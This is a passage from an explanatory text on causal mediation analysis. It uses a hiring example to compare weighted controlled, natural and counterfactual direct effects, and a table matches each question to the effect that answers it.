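Weighting the controlled effect by the whole population can make a company look worse even when it treats each type of applicant exactly as before. If a training scheme doubled the share of x1 with the credential from 40% to 80%, the share of all applicants with the credential would rise from 60% to 80%. The weighted controlled effect would then grow from −0.12 to −0.16 because more people would be exposed to the penalty. The larger figure would be useful for counting the people harmed, but misleading for checking whether the company had improved.

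Every single-figure summary has this problem, including the natural and counterfactual effects, so it is not a reason to prefer those two effects. But their weights describe particular people, such as the members of x0 as they are, whereas the weights in P(m) describe a lottery in which everyone has the same chance of holding the credential. Few courts or regulators would have a reason to ask about such a lottery. An analyst who wants one number for the applicants whom the company penalised can weight the controlled differences by the characteristics of members of x1, which gives −0.104, the direct effect with their actual credentials.

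### Which effect fits which question

The table gives the most suitable effect for each question and its value in the original hiring example. Each question is about the effect of belonging to x1 instead of x0.

| Question | Suitable effect | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Does religion directly influence hiring for any recorded type of applicant? | Controlled effects at every combination of credential and region | −0.10 and −0.30 with the credential, 0 without it |
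| How much would religion directly change hiring if every applicant held the credential? | CDE(1) | −0.20 |
| How much would it change hiring if a lottery gave the credential to the same share of applicants as hold it now? | Weighted controlled effect | −0.12 |
| If everyone had the credentials they would have had as members of x0, how much would treating them as members of x1 change hiring? | Natural direct effect | −0.16 |
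| How much would the hiring rate of x0 change if the company treated its members as it treats x1? | Counterfactual direct effect for x0 | −0.112 |
| How much would the company's treatment cost members of x1 if they had the credentials they would have had as members of x0? | Counterfactual direct effect for x1 | −0.208 |
| How much does the company's treatment cost members of x1 with the credentials they actually have? | Direct effect for x1 with actual credentials | −0.104 |
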